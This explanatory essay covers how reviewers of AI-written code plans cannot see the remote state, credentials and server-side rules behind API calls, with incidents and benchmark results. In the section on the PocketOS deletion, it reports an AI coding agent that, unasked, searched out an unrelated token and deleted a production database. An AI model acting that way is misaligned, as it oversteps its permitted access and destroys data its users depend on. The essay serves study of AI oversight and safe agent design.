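# External API calls and remote state in AI plans written as code

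## What a reviewer can and cannot read in a line that calls a remote service

A code-based plan is a program that an AI system writes and submits for review before it runs. The reviewer, who may be a person or another AI system, decides whether it may run based on the program text and any attached evidence. Much of the text is ordinary code, such as arithmetic, loops and conditions, whose behaviour a competent reader can work out. Other lines are remote calls, which send requests to a service that neither the plan's author nor its reviewer controls, such as a payment processor or a customer database. Each call goes through an API (application programming interface), which defines the requests the service accepts and the form each must take. The data and settings that the service holds are called remote state, and other people and programs can also change them. An effect is any lasting change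 that a call causes, whether or not it is specified in the request.

A reviewer can see the request in the program text but not what the service will do in response. A call to delete customer 4417 looks the same whether the service permanently erases the record, hides it for thirty days, or rejects the call because of an unpaid invoice.

### Why AI systems write plans as programs

AI agents, language models that act through software tools, have mostly used those tools one at a time. The model outputs a call, the surrounding software runs it, and the model receives the result before choosing the next step. Many tools now reach models through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic launched in November 2024. Each tool on an MCP server has a tool description, which contains its name, its input format and a written explanation of what it does.

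An agent that calls tools directly can use many tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Anthropic's November 2025 post *Code execution with MCP* describes an agent that fetches a meeting transcript from Google Drive and attaches it to a sales record. The whole transcript passes through the model twice, which can add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. An agent connected to thousands of tools may also have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool descriptions before it gets to the user's request. If the model writes a short program instead, it can load only the descriptions it needs and leave the transcript in the program's memory. In Anthropic's example, selective loading alone cut token use from 150,000 to 2,000.

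The network company Cloudflare had published the same idea a few weeks earlier. In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai (2025) added a second reason for it: models have seen real code from millions of open-source projects, but only a small and contrived set of tool calls. Their system turns each MCP tool into a TypeScript function, and the model writes a program that calls those functions. Carey, in a later Cloudflare post with the same main title, calls such code a "compact plan". Two tools, one to search Cloudflare's API and one to run code against it, gave a model access to more than 2,500 kinds of request and took up about 1,000 tokens, whereas separate tools for all of them would have taken up 1.17 million.

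The savings depend on the task. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* reports about 38% fewer billed input tokens, with no loss of accuracy, on a project-management benchmark with 75 tools. On a customer-service benchmark where each turn needs only one or two calls, costs rose by about 8%. The pattern has still spread. In *What is Codemode*, Ronacher (2026) explains why the coding agent Pi adopted it, and InfoQ's *Claude Code Adds Experimental Code Mode to Orchestrate Tool Calls with JavaScript* (November 2026) reports that Anthropic added it to its own programming agent.

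These products put the review in different places. In Claude Code's automatic mode, a classifier "reviews the code, not each tool call", according to Anthropic's *Run tool calls from code with Code Mode*. By default, the user sees the calls and has to open a separate view to read the code. Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works* describes a program that stops at any call that needs approval, so the application can show a user the method and its arguments. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* advises developers to keep writes and approval-sensitive actions out of programs by default, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary".

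Some researchers would separate writing a plan from executing it, for safety as well as cost. Eric Drexler, at the University of Oxford, proposed an "open agency" model in which generative models produce many candidate plans, independent critics compare them, and other systems carry out the chosen one in small, monitored steps. He contrasts this with a single agent that both plans and acts, and whose plans may stay hidden inside it. A follow-up, *Role Architectures*, reserves the choice among plans for people, with AI systems helping to evaluate and explain them. This approach requires plans that their judges can understand. Drexler grants in a footnote that the components that execute a plan must be able to interpret it as actions, while people can do so only "with caveats". Remote calls show why the caveat is needed. The executing component can process the line and a person can understand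 the request, but the line doesn't show what the call will result in.

### An account-closing script

Suppose a company asks an AI system to close the accounts of customers who have stopped buying. The system submits this program:

```
const dormant = await crm.searchCustomers({ lastOrderBefore: "2024-12-01" });

for (const c of dormant) {
  await payments.refund({ account: c.paymentId, amount: c.balance });
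  await crm.deleteCustomer({ id: c.id });
  await mail.send({ to: c.email, template: "account-closed" });
}
```

A careful reader can see that the script contacts a customer database, a payment processor and a mail provider. For each customer, it requests the refund first, then the deletion, then the email, and `await` makes it wait for each answer before continuing. It requests refunds and deletions only for customers that the search returned. No line catches errors, so if a call raises one, the script stops and the remaining customers keep their accounts. A reviewer could also send the script back for correction because it sets no limit on the number of customers or the total refunded, and it doesn't check what the refund call returns.

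A reviewer can see that the script ignores the payment service's response, but would have to look elsewhere to find out how that service reports a declined refund. Some services report it as an error, which would halt the script. Others return an ordinary response containing the word "declined", and the script would then delete the record of a customer who has received no refund.

The line also doesn't show whether the search matches forty customers or forty thousand, or whether it returns all of them or only the first hundred. A new customer who has never ordered may or may not count as having a last order before December 2024. `balance` could be what the company owes the customer or what the customer owes the company, in dollars or in cents. Type declarations, which are machine-readable notes on what each function accepts and returns, settle some of these questions when they exist. But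 in the example in Cloudflare's documentation, the declared output of a method that lists proposed code changes is `unknown`.

### What the outcome depends on

The missing information fits into a single expression. For any remote call,

(response, new state) = F_v(s, k, q, w)

where

- q is the request: the operation and its arguments;
- s is the remote state when the service handles the request;
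- k is the set of credentials that accompany the request, which determine whose authority it carries;
- v is the server's code and configuration, written as a subscript because a change in v changes the function itself;
- w is everything else that can alter the result, including timing, chance and the actions of other clients.

A reader of the program sees only q. Many systems deliberately keep credentials out of the program. Varda and Pai, for example, keep access tokens in a supervising program that adds them to each request after it leaves the generated code, so the AI system cannot write code that leaks them. This is good security practice, but it also means that a reviewer who reads `deleteCustomer` cannot tell whether the call uses an intern's account or an administrator's. The server's code usually belongs to another company. The values of s and w are not settled at the time of review,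 because they concern the moment of execution, which may come an hour or a week later. A change in remote state, permissions or server behaviour during that interval is called drift.

Even q is only partly visible. The search request stands complete in the text, but the refund request takes its account and amount from the search's response. If r₁ is that response and s₀ the state at the start, then

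(r₁, s₁) = F_v(s₀, k, q₁, w₁), and q₂ = g(r₁)

where g stands for the lines of the script that build the second request from the first answer. The reviewer can read q₁ and g. To know q₂ the reviewer would need r₁, which depends on all the inputs outside the text. The number of requests has the same problem. If the search returns n customers and nothing fails, the script sends 1 + 3n requests, which makes 121 for forty customers and 120,001 for forty thousand.

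A pause before each sensitive call, as in Cloudflare's runtime, fills in q because the arguments have values by then, but it does not fill in s, k, v or w. The pause also comes after earlier calls have taken effect, and Cloudflare's documentation warns that rejecting an action ends the run without undoing what came before it. A reviewer also would not read forty thousand approval prompts carefully.

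### How a remote call differs from a local one

Local and remote function calls both hide their details behind a name. *A Note on Distributed Computing* (1994), written by Waldo, Wyant and colleagues at Sun Microsystems, is the classic account of how they differ. Waldo and colleagues argued that programmers could not write exactly the same code for local and remote objects, as many designers at the time wanted, and named four differences between the two.

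The most obvious difference is latency, the delay before an answer arrives. In 1994 a remote call took ten thousand to a hundred thousand times as long as a local one. Waldo and colleagues considered latency the least fundamental of the four differences, since faster hardware or better design might shrink it. It also matters to a reviewer because a slow script gives the remote state more time to change between its first call and its last.

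Within one program, a variable can point to the record itself in memory. That pointer wouldn't work on another machine, so a program that uses remote data generally works with copies. In the account-closing script, `c.balance` is the balance at the time of the search. If a customer spends part of it while the loop is processing other customers, the script still requests a refund of the old amount.

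Partial failure is harder to engineer away. When a local program crashes, either the whole program stops or the operating system can tell which part failed. Across a network, one component can fail while the rest carry on, and no central component can determine what happened. To the caller, a broken network link looks just like a crashed server. Waldo and colleagues describe a programmer whose application kept giving up when a work queue was slow to answer. The programmer made it retry until it succeeded, and some jobs then ran two, three or four times because the "failed" requests had arrived. Repairing the queue could not help, since its interface had no field for a request identifier that would reveal duplicates. The same problem arises with present-day agents. According to Anthropic's documentation for programmatic tool calling, if a tool returns no result within about four minutes, the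 running program gets a time-out error and Claude typically retries the call. Repeating a database query does little harm, but repeating a refund may pay the customer twice unless the operation is idempotent, meaning that doing it again leaves the same state as doing it once.

The fourth difference is concurrency. Other clients act on the same data at times the program cannot control. Waldo and colleagues describe a client that tries to remove a name from a directory and loses its connection before receiving confirmation that the removal succeeded. Another client then adds the same name, and the first client's retry deletes the new entry. Each line of the retry loop is sensible on its own, and a reader who assumed that no other client could change the data would approve it.

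Sun's network file system hid the difference between local and remote operations from anyone reading a program. Existing programs could open and read files on a distant server without being modified, using the same commands as for local disks. Depending on a setting, a server failure either caused errors that the programs weren't written to handle, so they could easily corrupt their files, or froze the programs until the server came back. Code Mode also hides some of the difference, because it presents remote tools to the model as ordinary typed functions, although a reader can see from `await` that the answer comes from elsewhere and may take time.

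### Two ways to treat an unknown call

To reason about the script, an analyst has to substitute something for F_v. One option is to assume that the call may return any response and leave the remote state in any condition. This assumption is sound, meaning that it never excludes an outcome that could occur. It still lets the analyst draw some conclusions about requests. The script sends no deletion request for a customer until that customer's refund call has returned without an error, and in a sandbox that blocks other network access it contacts no fourth service. But the analyst can conclude almost nothing about effects, including whether the customer has the money, whether the record is gone, or whether deleting one customer left the others alone. The assumption also doesn't distinguish a call that adds a note to a record from one that wipes the database, so it is of little use to someone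 who has to approve one and refuse the other.

The other option is to replace the service with a simplified stand-in. In the stand-in, a refund pays out the stated amount and sets the balance to zero, a deletion removes exactly one record, and an email sends one message. The analyst can then show that every customer in the search result ends up with a refund, no record and one email. Varying the stand-in can also expose mistakes. For example, if it returns an ordinary "declined" response to a refund, the analyst can see that the script deletes customers who haven't been paid, before any real customer is affected. These conclusions apply to the real service only to the extent that the stand-in matches it.

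That match often rests on the tool description, because the model has nothing else to use. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, call this a "visibility gap". Their example is a tool whose description mentions only weather queries, but whose code also saves the city to a usage history, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service. A stand-in built from the description would treat the call as a harmless read. Shi and colleagues compared descriptions with code for 19,200 tools on 2,214 servers and found a mismatch in 9.93% of them. Their checker relies on a language model, so the figure includes some errors. Taken at face value, it implies that four tools drawn at random would include at least one misdescribed tool about a third of the time. But the mismatches are concentrated in a small share of servers,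 so a plan that uses well-maintained services should encounter fewer of them.

Waldo and colleagues described a similar choice for programmers, who could treat every object as local and have programs break because they ignore real failures, or treat every object as remote and make even simple programs laborious to write. They advised keeping the difference visible and giving remote interfaces the operations a caller needs to recover. An analyst can take a similar middle course by first assuming that a call may do anything, then ruling out particular outcomes when evidence shows they cannot happen. If the customer database has no access to the payment processor, directly or through another service, then `deleteCustomer` cannot reverse a refund, whatever else it does. The evidence has to come from outside the program text, and it needs a date because the service's owner can change that access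 after the review.

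## Server-side rules, triggers and defaults that add unrequested effects

When a remote call changes a record, the service often runs its own code in response. That code can change other records, notify other companies or schedule a job for next month, and none of this appears in the request. The code is part of v in the expression above, which stands for the server's code and configuration. To approve a call that deletes a customer record, a reviewer would need to know what else the service does in response.

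### How one request sets off further changes

A database trigger is the simplest case. According to *Overview of Trigger Behavior* in the manual for PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, a trigger runs a particular function whenever a certain type of operation occurs. The function can run before or after the database inserts, updates or deletes a row. A function that runs before an insert or update can change the new values, so the database may store something other than what the request contained.

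Triggers can also set off other triggers. In an example from HCL's *Cascading Triggers*, a program deletes one manufacturer. A trigger then deletes that manufacturer's goods from the stock table, another deletes the matching items from customers' orders, and a third runs a procedure that logs those orders. HCL's database allows up to 61 triggers in one series before it returns an error. Many databases can do something similar without custom code. A table's designer can specify a cascading delete, which removes rows when the record they refer to is deleted.

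Business applications add another layer of rules. ServiceNow is a platform on which large organisations run IT support and other internal services. Its business rules are scripts that run when someone creates, updates or deletes a record, and its workflows are longer processes that may involve several steps and systems. *Do Enterprise Systems Need Learned World Models?* (Sethumadhavan Nair, Bechard and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes business rules that run before the database writes a record, after it does, and in the background. Each organisation writes its own rules and revises them over time (Mishra, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026, *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems*), so ServiceNow's public documentation can't list them.

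On Salesforce, a platform for managing customer records, even correcting a phone number starts a long sequence of server-side steps. Salesforce's *Triggers and Order of Execution* lists them, and one version of the list has 20. Some steps run flows, which are automated processes that administrators build. Several kinds of flow run in no guaranteed order, and any record they change also goes through the save procedure. Salesforce sends emails and starts queued jobs only after the database commits the changes, so a script that checks the record as soon as the call returns may miss their effects.

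These cascades all have the same structure. The service makes the changes named in the request, then any changes that rules trigger in response, then any that those changes trigger, and so on until no further rule applies. The program text shows at most the changes named in the request. Later changes can overwrite earlier ones, so even a reviewer with a list of every rule has to work out the order in which the rules run.

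### Tracing the delete line

The account-closing script contains the line `crm.deleteCustomer({ id: c.id })`. In a company with a fairly ordinary set of rules, that call might lead to the following:

1. The database deletes the customer's record, as requested.
2. A cascading delete removes the customer's addresses, orders and support tickets.
3. A trigger on the orders table subtracts the missing orders from last year's sales totals.
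4. A business rule emails the customer a farewell message, because the request omitted a `notify` parameter that defaults to `true`.
5. The database notifies the company's billing service, which cancels the customer's subscription.
6. The billing service sends a final bill for charges it had not yet collected.
7. Thirty days later, a scheduled job erases the customer's files from the archive.

The script's last line then sends a second farewell message. A customer who has just received a refund also receives a bill, and the sales report for a closed year has changed. The script gets the same short confirmation it would have gotten if only the first step had happened.

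This cascade is invented, but Stripe's billing documentation describes similar effects. The call in *Delete a customer* takes only the customer's identifier, but it also immediately cancels any active subscriptions and removes all card details. The response contains only the identifier, the object type and a `deleted` field, so it doesn't report either effect. The script selects customers by the date of their last order, so it could pick someone who has ordered nothing for years but still pays for a monthly subscription. According to Stripe's *Cancel a subscription*, when a caller cancels a subscription directly, the customer still owes any pending invoice items at the end of the billing period unless someone deletes those items. A reviewer would have to find out whether the charges also survive when deleting the customer cancels the subscription and removes the card.

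Deleting a customer has different effects at other companies. The call in Chargebee's *Delete a customer* deletes all the customer's subscriptions, invoices and credit notes, which could include the record of the refund the script just made. It also removes the customer's payment methods from the payment gateway, a separate system. The call in Polar's *Delete Customer* cancels subscriptions and revokes the customer's benefits but keeps the customer's information for past orders. At Buttondown, a newsletter service, deleting a subscriber does not cancel the Stripe subscription behind it, so the person could keep paying for a newsletter they no longer receive.

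The effects of an API call can also depend on parameters the caller omits. Autumn, a billing service that works with Stripe, has an optional `delete_in_stripe` parameter that defaults to `false`. A program that deletes a customer without setting this parameter removes the customer from Autumn but leaves the record at Stripe. A reviewer who reads only the program wouldn't know that the option existed.

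### A blank field at Google Cloud

In May 2024, an Australian pension fund, UniSuper, lost much of its computing infrastructure because of a default value. According to Google Cloud's *Sharing details on a recent incident impacting one of our customers* (2024), Google staff had used an internal tool to set up a private cloud for UniSuper in early 2023. They followed internal control procedures but left one parameter blank. The system therefore assigned a fixed term of one year, a default that Google did not know about at the time. When the term ended, the system deleted the private cloud.

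Google Cloud notifies customers before carrying out a deletion they requested, but this deletion came from the blank parameter, so UniSuper received no notice. iTnews' *UniSuper's Google Cloud environment was deleted* reported that the outage had lasted a week when UniSuper and Google Cloud explained it in a joint statement. The headline overstates the loss, because the system deleted only one private cloud in one region. UniSuper's Google account, its other private clouds and its backups in Google's storage service survived. Google Cloud credited those backups and third-party backup software with speeding up the recovery.

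The operators saw a request to create a private cloud, with one field empty. A second person checking the request would have seen no mention of deletion, and a test in the following weeks would have shown the private cloud working. Apparently nobody knew what the system did with a blank value, which someone would have needed to know to catch the mistake.

### A reviewed script at Atlassian

Atlassian makes workplace software such as Jira and Confluence. In April 2022 it wanted to remove an outdated app, Insight – Asset Management, from customers' sites. A site contains all the products a customer uses. Atlassian's engineers had a script for the job, but according to the company's post-incident review (Atlassian, 2022), the team requesting the deletion supplied the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the app on each site.

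The deletion API accepted identifiers for both apps and sites. It deleted whichever the identifier referred to, without warning whether that was an app or a site. Between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC on 5 April, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. Some customers had no access for up to 14 days.

Several safeguards failed to catch the error:

- Peer reviewers checked which endpoint (the address that receives a type of request) the script called and how it called it. They did not check what the identifiers referred to.
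- Engineers ran the script in a test environment, but the identifiers did not exist there, so the test could not reveal that they were wrong.
- The first run on real data covered 30 sites and worked perfectly. Its identifiers dated from before the misunderstanding and were correct.
- Internal monitoring raised no alarm, because the script used a standard deletion process. A customer reported the problem eight minutes after the run began.

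The deletion also removed some customers' contact information, so they could not open support tickets in the usual way and Atlassian could not immediately reach them.

Someone may also have run the script in the wrong mode. Atlassian's technology chief, Viswanath, says this happened in iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"*. He says the script could either mark sites for recoverable deletion or delete them permanently. But the later review attributes the outage to the identifiers and the missing warning.

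Unlike the operators at Google, Atlassian's reviewers could have read the whole request, since every identifier was available before the run. But they would have had to look up each identifier in the remote state to learn whether it belonged to an app or a site. Separate calls for deleting apps and deleting sites would have made the script's purpose visible, and the app call could have rejected the site identifiers. By November 2022, Atlassian had reduced the number of services that could carry out deletions and was preparing to add a delay before site deletions.

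### Whether AI systems anticipate hidden effects

An AI reviewer might be able to guess many side effects from general knowledge of business software. Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026), in *World of Workflows*, tested this on a ServiceNow system with more than 4,000 business rules and 55 active workflows. AI agents acted on the system through MCP tools. The benchmark has 234 tasks in four categories:

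- In 50 tasks, an agent carries out a job of about 13 actions while obeying a stated constraint, such as never publishing a flagged article.
- In 50 tasks, a model reads a finished sequence of actions and identifies which action broke which constraint.
- In 67 tasks, a model predicts the database changes that a sequence of actions will cause.
- In 67 tasks, a model works backwards from database changes to the actions behind them.

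In one example, an agent has to assign assets D and E to user X, and a constraint forbids giving anyone an asset that requires a higher clearance than they hold. X's clearance is exactly high enough for both. The first assignment gives X more than three assets, which triggers a hidden workflow that lowers X's clearance by one level. That change triggers a second workflow, which removes any asset X is no longer cleared for. Assigning E then breaks the constraint. The agent sees only responses confirming that its calls succeeded. In a code-based plan, the two assignments would be adjacent lines, and a reviewer who compared each with X's recorded clearance would approve both.

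In this system, one update to an incident (ServiceNow's term for a reported fault) produced 88 logged field changes in four tables: the incident itself, its service-level timers, a breakdown of those timers by assignee, and performance metrics. The tool for updating incidents accepts 13 fields besides the identifier, so the platform must have added at least 75 of the changes. The log leaves out changes to system tables, which can number in the hundreds for a single action.

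Gupta and colleagues ran the 50 agent tasks under two conditions. In one, agents saw only each tool's response. In the other, they also saw an audit log of every recorded field change after each action. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model reached the goal and the share in which it did so without breaking a constraint.

| Model | Goal reached, tool responses only | Goal reached within constraints, tool responses only | Goal reached, with audit logs | Goal reached within constraints, with audit logs |
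|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 22% | 2% | 32% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 6% | 42% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 32% | 4% | 58% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26% | 8% | 36% | 14% |

With tool responses alone, the models completed between one and four of the 50 tasks without a violation. Audit logs helped every model, but even the best still failed 35 tasks. The logs also roughly doubled the cost per task for Sonnet 4.5, from $1.79 to $3.60. Constraints made some tasks impossible, and no model recognised those, despite instructions to report them. The agents had to follow the listed steps in order, so they could not take a safer route to the same result. A program that runs as written has the same limitation unless its author includes checks.

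Finding violations in a finished sequence of actions is more like a reviewer's job. Models identified both the violating action and the constraint it broke in 4% to 6% of cases from tool responses, and in 24% to 42% with audit logs. But a reviewer has neither before the program runs, and has to predict the changes.

To score predictions, Gupta and colleagues used intersection over union. If P is the set of predicted changes and A the set of actual ones,

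IoU = |P ∩ A| / |P ∪ A|

so a model loses points both for changes it misses and for changes it invents. Averaged over sequences of one to five actions, GPT-5.1 scored 18%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Sonnet 4.5 each scored 22%. They predicted the complete set of changes correctly in only 5% to 9% of cases. Working backwards, they reconstructed the exact call in 18% to 28% of cases.

### Missing rules and faulty reasoning

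Those models date from late 2025, and their scores don't show whether they lacked the rules or could not follow them. In May 2026, Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues separated the two explanations with a benchmark built on invented database tables, so that models could not rely on memory. They tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Without the business rules, the models' predictions had an IoU of about 10%. With every relevant rule in the prompt, IoU rose to 38–42%. Agents that had to look up the rules themselves reached 30–32%.

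Without the rules, the models knew mostly about default values, such as a new user account starting out active and unlocked. They identified 56% to 58% of the fields affected by defaults, by the same overlap measure, and scored between 0% and 4% on changes that rules caused in other tables.

The model still made errors when it was given the rules. Sethumadhavan Nair and colleagues examined only two cases in detail, but both suggest that it has trouble with long chains of rules, which a human reviewer would also struggle to follow. In one, an agent marks an invoice as fully matched, which sets off six rules and 44 field changes. The model predicted 22 changes, of which 15 were correct, for an IoU of 29% (15/51). It followed the first two rules well but missed every change to the table of invoice lines. In the other, about overdue contracts, it predicted 85% of the changes from the first two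 rules and 4% of those from later ones. The model also tended to overlook the creation of new records, and to assume that a rule changed one record when the rule's code looped over many.

Experimenting with the system in advance seems to help more. Mishra and colleagues built a ServiceNow environment with nine tables and 25 rules, and let agents change records, watch what happened and write down the rules they inferred. Using these notes, three models predicted later changes with an IoU of 76% to 90%. The setting was easier than a real company's system, since it had few rules, all deterministic, and the agents could read the rule definitions. When the experimenters switched off one rule, none of the three models removed it from its notes, although each had edited the relevant fields and seen that the expected change did not occur. An audit log would not have shown whether the rule was still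 active, because it records that a field changed but not which rule changed it.

The most recent World of Workflows test, reported in *Safe, Persistent, and Evolving Agent Harness for Understanding Partially Observable Worlds* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used 20 of its agent tasks and four newer models: GPT-5.6-Terra, Kimi-K3, GLM-5.3-Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Acting on tool responses alone, the models completed 20% to 35% of the tasks without a violation. That is well above the 2% to 8% of January, but the comparison is rough because the newer test used fewer tasks.

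Gao and colleagues then added an approval program that checks each proposed action against the written constraints before it runs. Violations became rarer for all four models, but safe completion improved substantially only for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because the other models often left the task unfinished. Learning the hidden rules helped more. After each practice task, the system proposed rules that could explain unexpected changes and tested them in a fresh copy of the environment. One proposed rule was that the platform raised an asset's recorded cost only when it was above $10,000, which tests with cheaper assets disproved. Of the 54 rules the system learned across the four models, 49 were fully correct and five partly correct.

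With these rules, the models safely completed 65% to 80% of the tasks. GLM-5.3-Flash's score fell from 75% to 70% when Gao and colleagues removed the approval program, and to 40% when they removed the learned rules instead. An approval check can compare an assignment with user X's clearance, but it will pass a forbidden assignment if it doesn't account for the previous line lowering that clearance.

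The practice tasks were variants of the test tasks, so the learned rules were likely to be relevant. Learning them also took 11 to 23 experiments per model, averaging 13 to 19 calls each. The company with the account-closing script may have no spare copy of its customer database for such experiments, and it cannot delete real customer records to find out what else is deleted with them.

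## Credentials and targets: why the same line can do different things

A company that keeps a test copy of its customer database can run the same account-closing script on the copy and on the live data. The script calls `crm.deleteCustomer`, but it contains neither the address of the database nor the credential that gives access to it. Programs usually read both from settings outside the code, so that developers can test exactly the program they will later use. Depending on those settings, the same line might delete an invented customer from the test copy or a real one from the company's European or American database.

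The base address (the first part of the web address a program sends requests to) selects the server, and with it the remote state s and the server's code v in the expression F_v(s, k, q, w). The credential k determines which parts of s the call may read or change. On many services, the credential also selects the account, so a program with a different key works on a different set of customers.

Confusing the names of two settings can give a script the wrong credential. Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software and databases, has a command-line tool that needs a token, a long string of characters used as a credential. The commands in a script look the same whichever kind of token they use. According to a support bot's reply to veveeavatar in *My manus ai cannot use my railway token to config*, `RAILWAY_API_TOKEN` is for tokens that reach a whole account or workspace, while `RAILWAY_TOKEN`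 is for tokens that reach a single environment, such as the test version of one project.

### How much a credential allows

Railway's *Public API* describes three types of token. An account token lets its holder do anything its owner may do, in every workspace the owner belongs to. A workspace token gives access to everything in one workspace, and a project token gives access to one environment in one project. None of the three limits the holder to certain operations, such as managing domain names.

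Apps that act for a user get their access differently. The user approves a level of access (viewer, member or admin) and picks the projects it covers. That level is only a ceiling, as Railway explains, because the app can never do more than the user. The user may hold several roles on a project, some of them through groups, and Railway applies the highest. For one project, then,

access = min(approved level, max(role₁, …, roleₘ))

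where role₁ to roleₘ are the user's roles on that project. A plan's settings show at most the approved level. If that level is admin and the user is only a member, the app has member access until someone adds the user to a group with the admin role. The plan then gains admin powers, although nobody has edited it or its credential.

Too little access can also cause trouble. When Railway refuses a request, it still returns status code 200, which normally means success, and puts the refusal in a separate list of errors. A program that checks only the status code would miss the refusal, just as the account-closing script could miss a declined refund.

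### Permission changes take time to spread

Someone may change a permission between review and execution, and the change may not take effect at once. Large cloud systems enforce permissions on many machines, and an update reaches them at different times. Google Cloud's *Access change propagation* estimates that an edited access policy typically takes two minutes to spread, but may take seven minutes or longer. A change to a group's membership typically takes several minutes but may take hours. Removing someone from a group generally takes longer to spread than adding them, which can delay an administrator who is trying to stop a harmful program.

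While a permission change is spreading across servers, a revoked role may still work and a new one may not. The account-closing script could delete the first customer and then stop with an error on the second, because one server had received a new permission and another had not. Amazon Web Services' *Troubleshoot IAM* advises developers to verify that such changes have spread before production workflows depend on them.

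### Searches that leave out hidden rows

Credentials also affect what a program reads. PostgreSQL's *Row Security Policies* describes rules that restrict which rows each user can read or change. If a query matches a hidden row, the database leaves that row out of the results and reports no error.

Suppose the customer database works this way and 4,000 customers match the script's first line. An administrator's credential returns all 4,000. The credential of a regional sales manager, who may see only local customers, returns 40. If M is the set of matching customers and Vₖ is the set that credential k can see, the search returns

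M ∩ Vₖ

and nothing in the response indicates whether customers are missing. A reviewer who tried out the search with the manager's credential, and approved a plan that later ran with the administrator's, would have approved a hundred times as many deletions as expected.

A narrow credential isn't always safer, though, because a script can reliably check that a record doesn't exist only if its credential gives access to that kind of record. Suppose the script is changed to search for open complaints and skip any customer who has one. If the credential doesn't give access to complaints, the search returns an empty list, just as it would if there were none, and the script deletes customers who have open complaints.

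PostgreSQL offers a partial remedy. According to postgresqlco.nf, a reference site for the database's settings, switching off `row_security` makes a query fail if a policy would have filtered its results. PostgreSQL's backup tool does this by default, since otherwise a backup could lack rows without anyone noticing. A plan that needs a complete search could do the same, but a caller who reaches the database through a web API may be unable to change the setting.

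### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, which held its clients' live data, with a single call to Railway. The founder described the deletion on X the next day (Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*).

The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to Crane, it was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate setup for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided on its own to fix the problem by deleting a Railway volume, the storage attached to a service. It searched for a token and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom domains, and he writes that he did not know it could also delete volumes.

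Apart from the token and Railway's address, the request consisted of one operation:

```
volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...")
```

The identifier doesn't show whether the volume belongs to staging or production. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. The latest backup Crane could still use was three months old.

On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental companies that had no record of who they were. Crane restored the old backup and spent the day helping clients reconstruct bookings from Stripe payments, calendars and confirmation emails. Clients who had signed up in the previous three months were missing from the restored database, although Stripe was still billing them. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data.

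It did so on Sunday. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, confirmed in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) that his team restored the data within 30 minutes of his connecting with Crane. Much of the delay therefore seems to have come from reaching the right people.

### What Railway confirmed and disputed

Railway published its own account the following Tuesday, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. In it, Abdelwahab confirms the text of the call and that the agent used a token with account-wide access that it had found on the user's machine. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion was immediate because the agent called an older API route with no delay. Railway's dashboard held deleted volumes for 48 hours so that users could change their minds, a feature that Railway (2025) had announced eight months earlier.

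The two accounts differ on tokens. Crane wrote that every Railway token was "effectively root", meaning it could do anything, and that customers had been asking for narrower ones for years. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Both are partly right, because Crane could have chosen a token limited to a single environment, but not one limited to managing domains.

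They also differ on the backups. Crane believed they were gone, and he had good reason to, since Railway's *Backups* warns that wiping a volume deletes them all. Abdelwahab says the deletion made them look unavailable in the dashboard, and that Railway also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster. He doesn't specify which copy the restoration used. Customers had little reason to count on offsite copies. Ten days before the deletion, another customer asked whether Railway kept any copies of an overwritten volume (mihaelgirotto01-ai (2026), in *Volume accidentally overwritten*), and Railway's support bot answered that there were none beyond the backups customers set up themselves.

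Crane is the main source for what happened inside Cursor, including the staging task, the search for a token and the decision to delete. Abdelwahab agrees that nobody told the agent to delete a database, but Railway's servers would have received only the final request. Leib asked Cursor and Anthropic for comment, but the article includes no reply from either.

Crane also published the agent's explanation. The agent wrote that it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and that it had not checked whether the environments shared the volume's identifier. A language model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, but this mistake would have been easy to make. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a "volume instance", which is a volume in a specific environment. The deletion call takes a volume's identifier and permanently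 deletes all the volume's data. Railway's account doesn't address whether PocketOS's two environments shared a volume.

### Agent, token and server

Without being asked, the agent made a call to delete a volume, using a token that nobody had given it for the task. The token gave access to everything in the account and stayed valid for a long time. The server deleted the volume immediately, without requiring confirmation, and the same call left the customer unable to reach the backups.

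Some critics blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it," as Information Age reported. That is a weak defence, because an agent can use any credential it can read, whatever its owner meant it for. A reviewer who wants to know what an agent can do therefore has to consider every token on the machine, not just those the task requires.

Fixing any one of the three would probably have prevented most of the harm. If the agent had asked first, Crane could have refused. A token limited to the staging environment would probably not have worked on a production volume. With a 48-hour delay, Crane could have restored the volume himself. The delay is the most dependable fix, since it works however the agent behaves and whichever token it finds. Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026), from 1 May, announced that volume deletions through the API now have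 a delay. The text of the call has not changed, so a reviewer who approved it in March and again in May would have approved two different outcomes.

### What a reviewer can demand

Before approving a code-based plan, a reviewer could ask which identity it will use, which system it will run against, what that identity may do there, and when the credential expires. The program can check the first two itself. On Railway, a program with a project token can ask which project and environment the token belongs to. If the customer database offered something similar, the account-closing script could begin like this:

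```
const me = await crm.whoAmI();
if (me.user !== "account-closer" || me.environment !== "production-eu") {
  throw new Error("Wrong credential or target");
}
```

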